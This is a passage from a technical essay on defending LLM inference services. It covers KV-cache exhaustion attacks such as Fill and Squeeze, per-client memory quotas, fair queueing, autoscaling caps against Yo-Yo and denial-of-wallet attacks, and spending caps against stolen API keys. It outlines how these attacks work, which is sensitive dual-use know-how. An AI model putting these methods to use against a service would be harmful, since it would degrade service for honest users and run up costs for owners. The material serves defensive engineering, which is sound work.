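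A running request also needs more memory with every token the model generates. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* explains that when memory runs out, the server evicts requests to make room and recomputes them later. It typically evicts the request it admitted last and puts it at the front of the queue. When the server readmits that request, it has to reprocess the prompt and everything the model had already written. This uses GPU time and fills the memory again, which can cause another eviction.

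Fill and Squeeze combines the two effects by filling the cache, so that new requests can't start, and then keeping the server evicting and recomputing. Wang and colleagues tested it on three models, each on a single GPU with vLLM 0.11.2. The table gives averages over five runs for ordinary users.

| Model | Time to first token, normally | Under attack | p99 under attack | Time per token, normally | Under attack |
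|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 11.05 s | 400 s | 35 ms | 194 ms |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 97.83 s | 168 s | 68 ms | 244 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 5.31 s | 110 s | 38 ms | 90 ms |

A small share of very long waits accounts for much of the 11-second average on Qwen3-8B. On Gemma, the 99th-percentile wait is less than twice the average, so long waits must have been common. Each attack would have cost less than a dollar at the token prices the researchers assumed.

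Attacks that sent more requests didn't necessarily do more harm. Engorgio, one of the older long-answer attacks, sent 4,613 requests to Qwen3-8B without making other users wait longer, while Fill and Squeeze did more harm with 180. But some older attacks also filled the memory, and one of them raised the average wait on Gemma to 10.6 seconds. The finding that long answers don't delay other users therefore applies only to servers with memory to spare.

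It also depends on the serving software. SGLang, another open-source program, reserves room for up to 4,096 output tokens when it admits a request, so it can stop admitting requests while some memory is still unused. With Gemma running on SGLang, three older attacks caused average waits of 175 to 267 seconds, compared with 212 seconds for Fill and Squeeze.

### Which countermeasures the researchers measured

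The vLLM server in these tests had no per-client memory quotas and no input filters. Wang and colleagues discuss several ways to protect it but measured the effect of only two changes, neither of which was a full test of a defence.

The extra memory from spreading a model over four GPUs instead of two shortened waits considerably, and with eight GPUs an attack of the same strength no longer worked. This defence is expensive, and a larger attack might still succeed.

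Llama-3.1-8B, run with a maximum of 8,192 tokens for prompt and answer combined, also held up well. Under attack, its average time to first token was 127 milliseconds, slightly below the normal 144, though each token still took about 70% longer. The model also tends to end its answers early, so the length limit may not fully explain the result.

They only discussed the following measures.

| Countermeasure | What it should prevent | What it leaves open |
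|---|---|---|
| Memory quota for each client | One client filling the cache | Attackers with many accounts |
| Admitting small requests past a blocked large one | Head-of-line blocking | Slow tokens, and large requests that never start |
| Fair queueing | One client dominating the queue | Memory that running requests already hold |
| Output cap | Cache growth during very long answers | Long prompts, and honest users who need long answers |
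| Evicting the largest request first | Repeated eviction of small, recent requests | More recomputation for honest users of long documents |

The example service already caps answers at 3,500 tokens. An answer of that length takes up less than a quarter as much cache as the longest prompt the service normally accepts, so most of the remaining risk comes from prompts.

### A memory quota for each client

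vLLM divides the cache into small pages and gives them to requests as needed, a method called PagedAttention. It doesn't limit how many pages one customer can hold, as *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) points out. That paper proposes quotas at three levels: the whole pool, each department of a company, and each user session.

A server can combine a quota with other limits on a client. *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a scheme that gives each customer an allowance of tokens per second, cache memory and requests in progress. The sample customer gets 100 tokens per second, 2 gibibytes of cache and four requests in progress.

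In the small model used earlier, 2 gibibytes hold 16,384 tokens. That is enough for several short conversations, but not for one 16,000-token prompt with a 3,500-token answer. A quota must be at least as large as the largest request the service accepts, here 19,500 tokens, or some valid requests could never run. The example service sets its quota at 20,000 tokens, about 2.6 gigabytes.

The gateway enforces the quota by reserving memory before a request starts:

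1. A client sends a 6,000-token prompt. The gateway adds the output cap and reserves 9,500 tokens.
2. The client sends another prompt of the same length. The reservation rises to 19,000.
3. A third such request would bring the total to 28,500, so it has to wait until one of the others ends.

Clients whose prompts average no more than 1,500 tokens can still have four requests in progress. A replica's cache holds about 458,000 tokens, so it would now take 23 clients to fill it instead of six, or 18 if a long document is using its permitted share. Since 16 clients can fill the slots, memory is no longer the easiest resource to exhaust.

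The quota leaves some memory unused because most answers end far below the cap. The gateway could count only the tokens actually in the cache, but then a client might reach its quota mid-answer, and the server would have to stop or evict that answer. Cunningham instead lets some customers borrow capacity that others aren't using. In the example service, borrowed memory would be available again within 120 seconds, when the last request using it times out.

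In Cunningham's test, customers with guaranteed capacity had a p99 latency below 1.2 seconds during an overload, compared with more than 19 seconds without admission control. The system kept their latency low by holding back low-priority traffic, so the test doesn't show how much a memory quota alone would help.

### Letting small requests go first

With skip-ahead admission, the scheduler passes over a request that doesn't fit and admits the next one that does. In the earlier example, 11 small requests could start at once while the 16,000-token prompt waited.

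Skip-ahead admission doesn't free any of the memory that running requests hold, so answers may still be slow and evictions may continue. Wang and colleagues also point out that an attacker could take up the space with small requests. Skip-ahead admission therefore works best with a rule for whose small request goes next.

### How the Virtual Token Counter works

Fair queueing is such a rule. It comes from computer networks, where it divides a connection's capacity among several senders. If one sender doesn't use its share, the others can.

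Network schedulers often rely on knowing a packet's size before sending it, but a model server doesn't know how long an answer will be. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, dealt with this by updating each client's account while the model writes. Their Virtual Token Counter works as follows:

1. Every client has a counter that starts at zero.
2. When the server admits a request, it adds the number of input tokens, multiplied by a weight, to that client's counter.
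3. Each time the model writes a token, the server adds the output weight to the counter of the client who asked for it. In the experiments the weights were 1 for input and 2 for output.
4. When there is room for another request, the server takes the oldest one from the waiting client with the lowest counter.
5. When a client with nothing in the queue sends a new request, the server raises its counter to the lowest among the waiting clients, unless it is already higher.

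The last step stops clients from saving up unused service. Suppose a client returns after a quiet hour with a counter of 2,000, while the waiting clients have counters of 48,000 and 50,000. The server raises the returning client's counter to 48,000. Its first request should still start soon, but it can't use 46,000 units of service before another client gets a turn. A token bucket, by contrast, is designed to let clients save up for a burst.

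### How fair it is

Sheng and colleagues proved that if two clients both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive in that period differs by at most

2 × max(input weight × longest input, output weight × M),

where M is the largest number of tokens that fit in a running batch. The gap doesn't grow with time. It can't be zero, because the client with the lowest counter might take every free slot before its answers have raised its counter. Any scheduler that fills all available room and never interrupts an answer can end up with a gap of at least the output weight × M, so this method is within a factor of two of the best possible.

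If the example service counts only output tokens, with a weight of 1, a replica's 64 answers can contain at most 224,000 tokens. The difference between two clients is then at most 448,000 tokens, or 3.7 minutes of the replica's full output. Sheng and colleagues note that limiting each client's memory would reduce this difference, though it might leave some capacity idle. The limit of four requests in progress has a similar effect, because a client's counter can rise by at most 14,000 after its last request starts.

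A client with nothing running also has a maximum waiting time, which rises with the number of clients but doesn't depend on how fast the others send requests. If 16 hostile clients fill a replica at the same moment, even the client with the lowest counter may wait 112 seconds for a slot, and the service would refuse its request after 8 seconds in the queue. An owner could keep a few slots free for clients with nothing in progress, or use a scheduler that can interrupt running answers.

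In one experiment, a client sent 30 requests a minute while another steadily increased its rate until the server was overloaded. The first client's response time hardly changed. Every request had 256 input and 256 output tokens, so the experiment showed protection against a flood of requests but not against an attack on memory.

The researchers also replayed ten minutes of traffic from 27 clients, based on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. Smaller differences in the table mean more equal service.

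| Method | Average difference in service | Largest difference | Tokens processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 434 | 760 | 777 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 252 | 368 | 779 |
| 5 requests a minute per client | 84 | 144 | 340 |
| 20 requests a minute per client | 196 | 447 | 694 |
| 30 requests a minute per client | 309 | 694 | 747 |

The strictest rate limit gave the most equal service but wasted more than half of the server's capacity. The Virtual Token Counter wasted almost none. But it can't replace a rate limit on a paid-for service that adds replicas, because it lets a client use all the idle capacity, which can raise the owner's bill.

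### Fair queueing in current software

Owners can now get fair queueing without writing a scheduler, but they may have to switch it on. llm-d is an open-source system that distributes requests among model servers. When it has room for a request, it selects a priority level, then a client within that level, and then a request from that client's queue. Griffith and Saini (2026) announced in August, in *llm-d flow control*, that the feature was generally available in Red Hat's inference product.

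According to Red Hat's *Managing mixed workloads with priority queuing*, the default policy ignores which client sent a request, so one client can starve others at the same priority. To prevent this, the operator has to choose a round-robin policy. Version 0.8 of llm-d also serves requests in roughly the order they arrive unless the operator changes the settings.

An llm-d request names its client in a header. On a public service, the gateway should set this header itself from the account it has verified. Otherwise an attacker could use a new name for each request and get a separate share each time.

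When the model servers are full, Red Hat's software holds back requests of every priority until capacity becomes available. Fair queueing then decides whose request goes next, but every client still has to wait for running requests to release memory. If the chosen request is too large to fit, the published version of the Virtual Token Counter stops admitting requests, so that request can hold up smaller ones behind it (head-of-line blocking) unless the owner adds skip-ahead admission.

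### What equal token counts miss

Two clients that receive the same number of tokens can put very different loads on the server. If prompts are short, a client that requests only 3,500-token answers uses almost nine times as much memory over time as one that receives the same total in answers of typical length.

Long contexts also slow the other requests in the batch. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, kept 32 requests running and increased each one's context from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens. Each pass took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long on two models but only 1.1 times as long on a third, which compresses its cache, so a weight that is fair for one model may be quite wrong for another.

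Later schedulers track more than token counts. *Equinox* (2025) keeps separate counters for users' experience and for the resources they consume. *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* draws on millions of requests to Microsoft Copilot, where one application may need far longer texts or more model calls than another. Its system sets limits by application and combines them with a weighted counter.

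Fair queueing can also waste work when clients reuse cached text, because switching between clients may push out text that the next request needs. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) describes a scheduler that accounts for this and reports up to 2.87 times the throughput of the Virtual Token Counter. The scheduler also cut latency by a factor of up to 7.18 for clients slowed by others' traffic, compared with one that considered only cache reuse.

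### Why strict fairness can starve users of long documents

Some legitimate requests need far more than an equal share of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) estimates that a single request with a 128,000-token context takes about 40 gibibytes of cache on a model with 70 billion parameters. In the example service's smaller model, a 100,000-token contract with the longest answer needs 13.6 gigabytes, five times the ordinary quota. If that quota applied to everyone, the lawyer who sent the contract would never get an answer, even when the replicas were idle.

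Skip-ahead admission can have the same result without any quota. The contract can't start until 13.6 gigabytes are free at once, and a steady stream of small requests may take up memory as soon as it comes free. The scheduler can prevent this by letting other requests skip ahead for only a limited time, say 30 seconds, and then admitting nothing else until the contract fits. In the example service, the contract would then wait at most two more minutes, because every running request ends by then. But small requests would also have to wait, and an attacker could repeatedly cause such delays by sending long documents.

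A token counter would also penalise the lawyer after work on the contract had started. With weights of 1 for input tokens and 2 for output tokens, the contract immediately adds 100,000 to the lawyer's counter. If nine other clients always have requests waiting, a replica needs about 225 seconds to raise their counters to the lawyer's level, ignoring their prompts. A short follow-up question from the lawyer would probably exceed the queue limit before then. Sheng and colleagues describe a weighted version that entitles a client with five times the weight to five times the service. This would reduce the delay to 45 seconds, which is reasonable if the lawyer pays for the larger share.

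The example service already puts long documents in a separate queue. To guarantee that they can start, it also has to reserve 13.6 gigabytes, nearly a quarter of the cache, on each replica that accepts them. This reserved memory goes unused when nobody sends a long document. Long documents also need their own counter so that they don't delay the same customer's ordinary questions.

Lee and colleagues built Duru, a more flexible system. It estimates how long each agent's work would have taken on an otherwise empty server and gives priority to the agents that have fallen furthest behind an equal share. It skips requests that don't fit in the memory budget, but once an agent has fallen far enough behind, Duru admits it anyway and pauses others to compensate.

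Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru reduced the p99 of this delay by 44% on average, and its throughput was 92% to 127% of the baseline system's. Fairness improved in 14 cases and got worse in one, where long prompts slowed answers that were already running. The workloads were recorded from ordinary agents, so the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the exceptions to the memory budget.

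## How far should autoscaling be allowed to go?

Memory quotas and fair queueing divide a service's existing capacity, while an autoscaler adds capacity that the owner pays for, no matter who caused the load. The example service caps its autoscaler at 12 replicas, which limits their cost to $48 an hour.

### How the autoscaler chooses a number

Many model servers run on Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts, stops and replaces programs on a group of machines. By default, its autoscaler repeats one calculation every 15 seconds. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the basic rule as

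desired replicas = ceiling of (current replicas × measured value ÷ target value),

where "ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose the owner sets a target of 48 requests per replica, three quarters of its 64 slots, and counts both running and waiting requests. A flood arrives, and the 4 replicas now have 90 requests each. The rule gives

4 × 90 ÷ 48 = 7.5, rounded up to 8,

so the autoscaler starts four more. Fifteen seconds later, those four are still starting. Kubernetes counts them as idle, which lowers the average to 45, and it makes no change because 45 is within 10% of the target. Otherwise it would calculate 8 × 90 ÷ 48 = 15 and order seven more replicas for the same load.

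By default, the number of replicas grows quickly and shrinks slowly. Every 15 seconds, the autoscaler can double the number of replicas or add four, whichever is more. If the load were high enough, it could raise the target from 4 replicas to 64 within 45 seconds. When the load falls, it keeps the highest number it has calculated in the past five minutes. The only firm limit is the maximum the owner sets.

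### Which signal suits a language model

GPU utilisation can be a misleading measure of load because it shows only how much of the time the GPU is active. A replica keeps its GPU active almost continuously whether it is generating one answer or 64 at once. An autoscaler with a target of 80% utilisation could therefore start new replicas for a handful of users.

If autoscaling is based on GPU memory use, extra replicas would keep running after load falls. Google Cloud's *Best practices for autoscaling large language model (LLM) inference workloads with GPUs* explains that programs such as vLLM reserve memory in advance or never release it. The reading can therefore rise with load but doesn't fall afterwards.

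Google Cloud recommends scaling on queue length first, starting with a target of 3 to 5 waiting requests and raising it until requests wait as long as the owner will accept. The queue stays almost empty while slots are free, so this signal comes rather late. For services that need faster responses, Google Cloud suggests scaling on the number of requests already running. The example service's count of 48 includes both waiting and running requests.

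Neither number measures how large the requests are. *TokenScale* (2025) examined traffic from Microsoft's cloud for bursts in the number of requests and in the number of input tokens. Liu and Hu (2026), in *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving*, compared their effects in a simulator. At 8 requests a second, lengthening the prompts from 128 to 4,096 tokens raised the 95th-percentile time to first token from 40 to 693 milliseconds. With short prompts, increasing the rate from 8 to 20 requests a second raised it only from 55 to 95 milliseconds.

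The example service therefore has a second target of 70% KV cache use. Kubernetes calculates a replica count for each signal and uses the larger one. An attacker can push up either signal, so better measurement makes the autoscaler more accurate but no safer.

### How long a new replica takes to start

*Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports start-up times of 57 to 85 seconds for models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The servers already had the software installed and the model's weights on a local disk. One 7-billion-parameter model took 74.3 seconds to start, including 24.4 to compile the model, 12.6 to work out how much memory to give the KV cache, and only 6.9 to load the weights.

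Kim and colleagues reduced start-up to between 11 and 21 seconds by sharing compiled results between servers and doing general set-up in advance. Their two test servers emulated the shared memory hardware that the method needs, so most owners can't yet rely on such times. Liu and Hu put the start-up time of a new replica on Kubernetes at 2 to 10 minutes, as a server may first have to fetch 14 to 140 gigabytes of weights. For the example service, the assumed start-up time is 3 minutes.

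*Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) describes systems that keep an initialised replica in "warm sleep" and wake it within seconds. This suits an owner whose models share a pool of GPUs, but an owner with one model would still have to pay to keep a GPU available for the replica.

Once a model is ready, it produces the first token of an answer to a 1,000-token prompt in 0.08 to 0.81 seconds, according to *InstantInfer* (2026). Starting a new replica takes three minutes. The example service refuses requests after 8 seconds in the queue, so a new replica never helps the requests that caused the autoscaler to start it.

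An autoscaler can start replicas earlier by measuring how fast the load is rising and projecting the load forward by the time a replica takes to start. Liu and Hu tested this on a real cluster of up to four replicas, with an artificial 60-second delay. The share of requests that waited over two seconds for a first token fell from 63.5% to 3.7%. In their simulator, the share fell from 20.9% to 1.4%. However, the forecasting autoscaler also ran an average of 9.9 replicas there instead of 4.8, which probably explains part of the improvement.

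A maximum is even more necessary when autoscaling uses forecasts, because forecasting can also exaggerate an attack. If 20 clients in the example service, all within their limits, started 80 requests at once, the requests would need less than two replicas. With a 3-minute start-up and the smoothing that Liu and Hu used, the first forecast would rise by about 300 requests, enough for six or seven replicas.

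### Attacks that exploit autoscaling

A steady flood of requests to a service that scales without a limit mainly harms the owner's finances, which is called denial of wallet or economic denial of sustainability. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) describes the same harm on serverless platforms, where customers pay for each run of a program.

A Yo-Yo attack harms users as well as the owner. *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms* (Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides, 2017) describes how an attacker can alternate bursts of traffic with pauses. During each burst, the service is slow until new machines are ready. When the attacker pauses, the owner pays for idle machines until the autoscaler removes them, and the service is back at its normal size when the next burst begins.

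In *DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism*, the thesis behind that paper, Cohen Gadol (2016) calculated the damage to a website with 10 machines and 10,000 requests a minute. The attacker added 20,000 requests a minute, and the site took three minutes to detect the overload and start more machines. A steady flood raised the average number of machines by 200%, with almost no lasting overload. A Yo-Yo attack used half as much traffic, yet raised the number of machines by 166% and the average load on each by 100%. A small test on Amazon's cloud showed the same pattern. Errors continued after the attack ended, and Cohen Gadol suspected that retries were one reason.

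In *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, Ben David and Bremler-Barr repeated the attack on Google's cloud in 2021. They sent 20 times the normal traffic for 10 minutes, paused for 20, and started again. The service grew from 4 copies of its program to 120, and from 4 machines to 32. They put the economic damage at 5 times the normal level, compared with 7 times for a constant flood that used three times as much traffic. Responses were 15% slower on average, compared with 66% slower without Kubernetes. Kubernetes could start new copies on spare machines in under 30 seconds.

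These experiments used ordinary web programs, which start much faster than a GPU replica. Suppose a three-minute burst takes the example service from 4 replicas to 12. The eight new replicas become ready just as the burst ends, then sit idle for another five minutes. They cost $4.27 and handle almost no requests. Without a maximum, a burst that took the service to 40 replicas would add $19.20.

Billing rules can increase the damage. If the provider charged for whole hours, the eight replicas would cost $32. *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability* (Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where hourly charges removed any financial reason to scale down. It also notes that a regular Yo-Yo pattern is easy to detect, so a careful attacker would probably imitate a natural rise in demand.

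Chamberlain and colleagues made scaling decisions partly random, which cut per-minute charges by 9.6% with very few dropped requests. They measured that saving under ordinary traffic, so it is a poor guide to how well the method would protect against an attack.

Serverless platforms have a related weakness when one part of a service scales faster than another. Bremler-Barr and Czeizler (2023) attacked a program that could start thousands of copies at once but relied on a database that took minutes to scale. The attack ran 30% of the time and roughly doubled the database's cost. They recommend limiting the fast part to what the slow part can handle. In a model service, the gateway should likewise admit only as many requests as the running replicas can serve.

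### Setting the maximum

The example service usually peaks at 8 replicas. The owner sets the cap 50% higher, at 12. If one replica fails, the other 11 can still handle 37% more than the usual peak.

| Cap (replicas) | Highest cost per day | Typical answers per second | Hostile clients that fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $768 | 40 | 320 |
| 12 | $1,152 | 60 | 480 |
| 16 | $1,536 | 80 | 640 |
| 40 | $3,840 | 200 | 1,600 |

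At the normal size of 4 replicas, the service costs $384 a day. With the cap, the 62-hour weekend attack described earlier would cost at most $2,976 instead of $9,920.

More replicas can absorb a larger attack, but an attacker can often add accounts more cheaply than the owner can add GPUs. A small company could not afford to set its cap high enough to absorb an attack from 20,000 accounts, the number that one network of resellers ran at Anthropic.

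The owner needs to cap machines as well as replicas, because Kubernetes scales the two separately and most cloud providers charge for machines. In the 2021 test, machines stayed on for about ten minutes after the last program on them had stopped.

Some services may not need autoscaling. In Liu and Hu's simulation, a fixed 8 replicas gave fewer late responses than their best simple autoscaler, which averaged 9.5 replicas, though the fixed number was chosen with knowledge of the traffic. Always running 8 replicas would cost the example service $768 a day, even during an attack.

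### Limiting how fast replicas start and stop

Kubernetes also lets the owner limit how fast scaling happens, which matters because some settings allow it to reach the maximum within minutes. Kubernetes' *KEP-853*, a design document for these controls, gives an example in which the number of replicas rises from 1 to 10, 100 and then 1,000, one step a minute.

The example service adds at most four replicas in any five minutes. It can grow from its normal size to its usual peak immediately, but has to wait before it can reach 12. This limits the cost of a three-minute burst to $2.13 instead of $4.27. The drawback is that a surge of legitimate traffic beyond the usual peak gets its last four replicas five minutes later.

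Cohen Gadol recommends adding machines quickly and removing them gradually, so that the extra machines are still running when the next burst arrives. This costs more if no further burst comes. If the example service waited ten minutes after a peak of 12 replicas and then removed two every five minutes, the idle replicas would cost $9.33, compared with $2.67 under the default five-minute wait.

The slower schedule is reasonable for an owner who has set a cap, since repeated bursts can't push the bill above $48 an hour. Before a replica shuts down, it should stop taking new requests and finish its current answers, which takes up to 120 seconds here.

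### Separate pools for paying and anonymous users

If all traffic shares one pool, anonymous requests can use the whole cap. Suppose a quarter of the example service's load comes from people who haven't signed in. The owner could give them a separate pool of 1 to 3 replicas and leave 3 to 9 for signed-in customers. A flood of anonymous requests would then cost at most $12 an hour, and the signed-in customers' pool could still scale to 9 replicas.

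Separate pools waste some capacity, because one can be full while the other is idle. The owner could let anonymous requests use idle slots in the paying users' pool, but would then have to wait up to 120 seconds to get those slots back.

Another approach separates traffic by how suspicious it looks. In *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026), a classifier sends suspected attack traffic to decoy servers that don't scale, and when an attack starts, the system cuts the real service's maximum from 5 copies to 1. *SPARK* (2026) combines autoscaling with a filter that scores traffic by how legitimate it appears.

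Both depend on recognising the attack. The first was built to detect programs that scan a website for hidden files, which behave quite differently from its visitors, but an attacker's request for a very long answer can look exactly like a customer's. Lowering the maximum during an attack also takes capacity from honest users when they already have the least, so I would keep the cap unchanged and separate users by account type, which the gateway can verify.

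### What happens at the cap

Cohen Gadol warns that a limit on machines can itself cause a denial of service. Suppose the example service has reached 12 replicas and can complete 60 typical answers a second, but 90 requests arrive each second. With an unlimited queue, 9,000 requests would be waiting after five minutes, and a new one would need 150 seconds to reach the front, longer than its 120-second timeout. The owner would be paying for 12 busy replicas while almost nobody received an answer.

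OWASP recommends "graceful degradation", which means keeping part of the service working under heavy load. The basic method is load shedding, in which the gateway refuses some requests immediately so that the replicas can serve the rest. If the replicas answer 60 requests a second and the maximum wait is 8 seconds, the queue can hold 480 requests. When the queue is full, the gateway refuses new requests and tells the client when to try again. About two thirds of requests then get a full answer after a short wait.

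The queue limit has to change with the service's current speed. If every answer ran to the 3,500-token cap, the 12 replicas could complete only 6.9 requests a second. A queue of 480 would then take 70 seconds to clear, and the right limit would be 55.

The gateway should refuse anonymous requests first, then background jobs that can wait. Among the remaining clients, fair queueing decides who goes next.

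The service can also use less computing time for each request. The figures below are hypothetical and apply when the service is running at its cap of 12 replicas.

| Measure | Typical answers per second | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 60 | Nothing |
| Answers 30% shorter on average | 86 | Detail |
| One replica runs a smaller model that is four times as fast | 75 | Quality, for about a quarter of answers |

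The first change can be to tell the model to be brief, although it may ignore the instruction. Lowering the output cap is more reliable, but a hostile client still holds 1.6 slots on average, so the owner has to lower the rate limit too. Cutting the limit from 50 to 25 tokens a second reduces that average to 0.8 slots, and an attacker then needs 960 clients to fill the 12 replicas.

The smaller model must already be running when the service reaches the cap, because loading it during an overload would take a replica out of use for a minute or more. Users should know which model answered them. For medical questions, or for agents that change files or spend money, refusing the request may be better than answering with a weaker model.

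### When the demand is real

A product launch or a mention on the news can cause a surge in traffic that looks much like an attack, and refusing those customers may cost more than serving them. Four extra replicas cost $16 an hour and can generate 72,000 typical answers in that time, which would bring in $72 if the service earns a tenth of a cent per answer. A fixed cap would lose this revenue and give new customers a poor first impression.

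A cap can also become too low without anyone noticing. If peak demand grows by 10% a month, it passes the 12-replica cap in the fifth month, and the service starts refusing customers on ordinary busy days.

A fixed cap works even when nobody is monitoring the service. An autoscaler cannot reliably tell new customers from new fraudulent accounts. If the cap turns away real customers, the owner loses some sales until someone raises it, whereas uncapped scaling in response to fraudulent traffic costs more every hour until someone notices. A free service loses money on every additional answer, so there is little reason to let it scale up automatically.

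The pool for paying customers can reasonably have a higher cap than the anonymous pool, because their payments cover the extra replicas as long as the price per million tokens is above the owner's cost of 56 cents. Usage from stolen keys or cards is an exception, since the owner may have to refund it later.

For the example service, I would keep the cap at 12 replicas and make it easy for a person to raise. An alert goes out at 10 replicas. Whoever is on duty checks whether the load comes from established accounts, and can then raise the cap to 20 for four hours, after which it returns to 12 automatically. If that decision is wrong, it adds at most $128 in cost. The owner can schedule the same increase before a launch, and should start the replicas early because each takes three minutes to become useful.

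## Can a spending cap stop a runaway bill?

The limit of 12 replicas protects an owner who rents GPUs, but a company that pays another company by the token needs a spending cap. The cap can stop a runaway bill, but it usually takes effect some minutes after spending reaches it, and the customer pays for whatever runs in those minutes.

### What thieves have spent with stolen keys

Anyone with a copy of an API key can use it, and the provider bills the key's owner. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Google's incident response firm Mandiant, describes a growing trade in such access. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's main figures of over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they shut the thieves out.

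Much of the stolen access goes to resellers. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a reseller that passed almost $1 million in model costs to a victim company while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. In another case, attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. Several victims had never switched on the AI services that appeared on their bills, so they had no reason to set limits for them.

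Small accounts can run up large bills too. The Hacker News (2026) cites a user's unconfirmed report of $82,314.44 in charges on a stolen Google key between 11 and 12 February 2026. The user normally spent $180 a month, so the charges equalled about 38 years of ordinary use.

The most detailed account comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine when a software fault silently disabled the login page. An attacker found the machine, obtained a key and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) estimates that the stolen credits were worth about $600,000, though the model's developer had given them to METR for free.

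METR gives several reasons why it didn't notice for so long. Its staff often run very large tests and were used to seeing odd errors, many of them spurious. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone which requests had hit a rate limit. METR also wasn't paying for the tokens, so no bill or budget would have stopped the use, and the provider didn't offer spending limits for that kind of key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

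### What a valid key gets past

A thief with a company's provider key sends requests straight to the provider, bypassing the company's own gateway. If the stolen key belongs to one of the example service's customers, the thief's requests still go through the gateway but look like that customer's.

| Layer | Stolen provider key | Stolen key of an example service customer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Only the provider's limit applies, and it allows for the company's whole traffic | The thief can use 50 tokens a second, which costs the owner $2.40 a day |
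| Input checks | Only the provider's apply | Ordinary requests pass |
| Timeouts and output cap | Only the provider's apply | Each answer ends at 3,500 tokens, and the thief asks for another |
| Autoscaling cap | None, because the provider supplies the capacity | The total stays within 12 replicas |

The second kind of theft does little damage unless the thief has many keys. The first costs the victim much more, especially if the thief can create new identities inside the victim's cloud account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on an attacker who got around rate limits by "continuously creating and deleting short-lived service accounts", which are identities for programs, while watching the provider's billing pages to see how much the victim owed. A limit on each service account doesn't stop this, but a limit on the whole project's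 spending includes every account.

### Alerts, quotas, prepaid credit and hard caps

| Control | What happens at the limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Someone gets a message, and use continues | Nobody acts on it in time |
| Quota | The provider refuses requests until the next minute or day | Spending continues at the permitted rate for as long as the attack lasts |
| Prepaid credit | Requests fail when the credit runs out | Automatic top-ups keep adding credit |
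| Hard cap | The provider refuses requests until the next month, or until someone raises the cap | It takes effect late, and honest users lose the service too |

With prepaid credit, an owner can lose roughly the balance at most, but automatic top-ups remove that protection. Google's *Billing* gives the example of adding $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. A thief who spends $100,000 in a day would trigger a top-up every minute and a half. Google therefore lets customers set a monthly maximum for automatic top-ups.

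Providers also set spending ceilings, but these tend to rise with use. Google limits new paying Gemini API customers to $250 a month, then automatically raises the ceiling to $2,000 and later to $20,000 to $100,000 or more as they spend. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* describes similar automatic increases. A thief's spending could help qualify the victim for a higher ceiling, so an owner who needs a firm limit has to set their own.

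According to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, many providers don't limit how many tokens an account can use because they don't want to interrupt customers whose needs are hard to predict. These providers bill for the total usage at the end of the cycle, so a victim may not learn of the theft until the bill arrives.

### Why a cap acts late

A provider can't calculate the price of an answer until the answer ends. The billing system then has to collect usage records from many servers, apply prices and discounts, and add the result to the customer's total. If the total has passed the cap, the servers that accept requests have to receive that information before they can refuse any more. Meanwhile, the customer's programs, or a thief's, keep sending requests.

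The amount spent beyond the cap is

overshoot = spending rate × delay.

Gemini project caps have a delay of about 10 minutes, and customers pay for the overshoot (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). Full billing data takes much longer. Actual costs usually appear within a day but can take more than 24 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. The next table applies both delays to the cases above.

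| Case | Average spending per minute | Overshoot after 10 minutes | Overshoot after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: $600,000 in three weeks | $20 | $198 | $28,600 |
| Stolen Google key: $82,314 in two days | $29 | $286 | $41,200 |
| Google's report: $100,000 in one day | $69 | $694 | $100,000 |
| Assumed worst case: $1 million in eight hours | $2,083 | $20,833 | $3 million |

The worst case assumes that the thieves who spent almost $1 million did so as quickly as others made the 500,000 calls. Sugue describes the two separately, so the worst-case figure is useful for planning but isn't a measurement. The other rates are averages, so spending at the busiest moments was probably higher.

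A ten-minute delay is tolerable in the first three cases. In the worst case, a company with a $2,000 cap would owe almost $23,000. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford, but that margin would not cover an overshoot of ten times the cap.

The cap also doesn't interrupt work in progress. Google Cloud lets running requests finish and charges for them. Google warns that batches of requests and long agent sessions can push spending past a Gemini project cap.

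Someone who notices the theft before the cap takes effect will probably delete the key, but the deletion can also be slow to take effect. Researchers at the security company Aikido found that deleted Google keys could remain usable for up to 23 minutes (Johnson, 2026, *Google API keys can remain usable for up to 23 minutes*). At $69 a minute, a thief could spend about another $1,600 in that time.

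### Limiting how fast money can be spent

The owner can't do much about the delay, but can limit the spending rate, the other factor in the formula. If a customer can spend no more than $20 a minute, a ten-minute delay costs at most $200, however many requests a thief sends.

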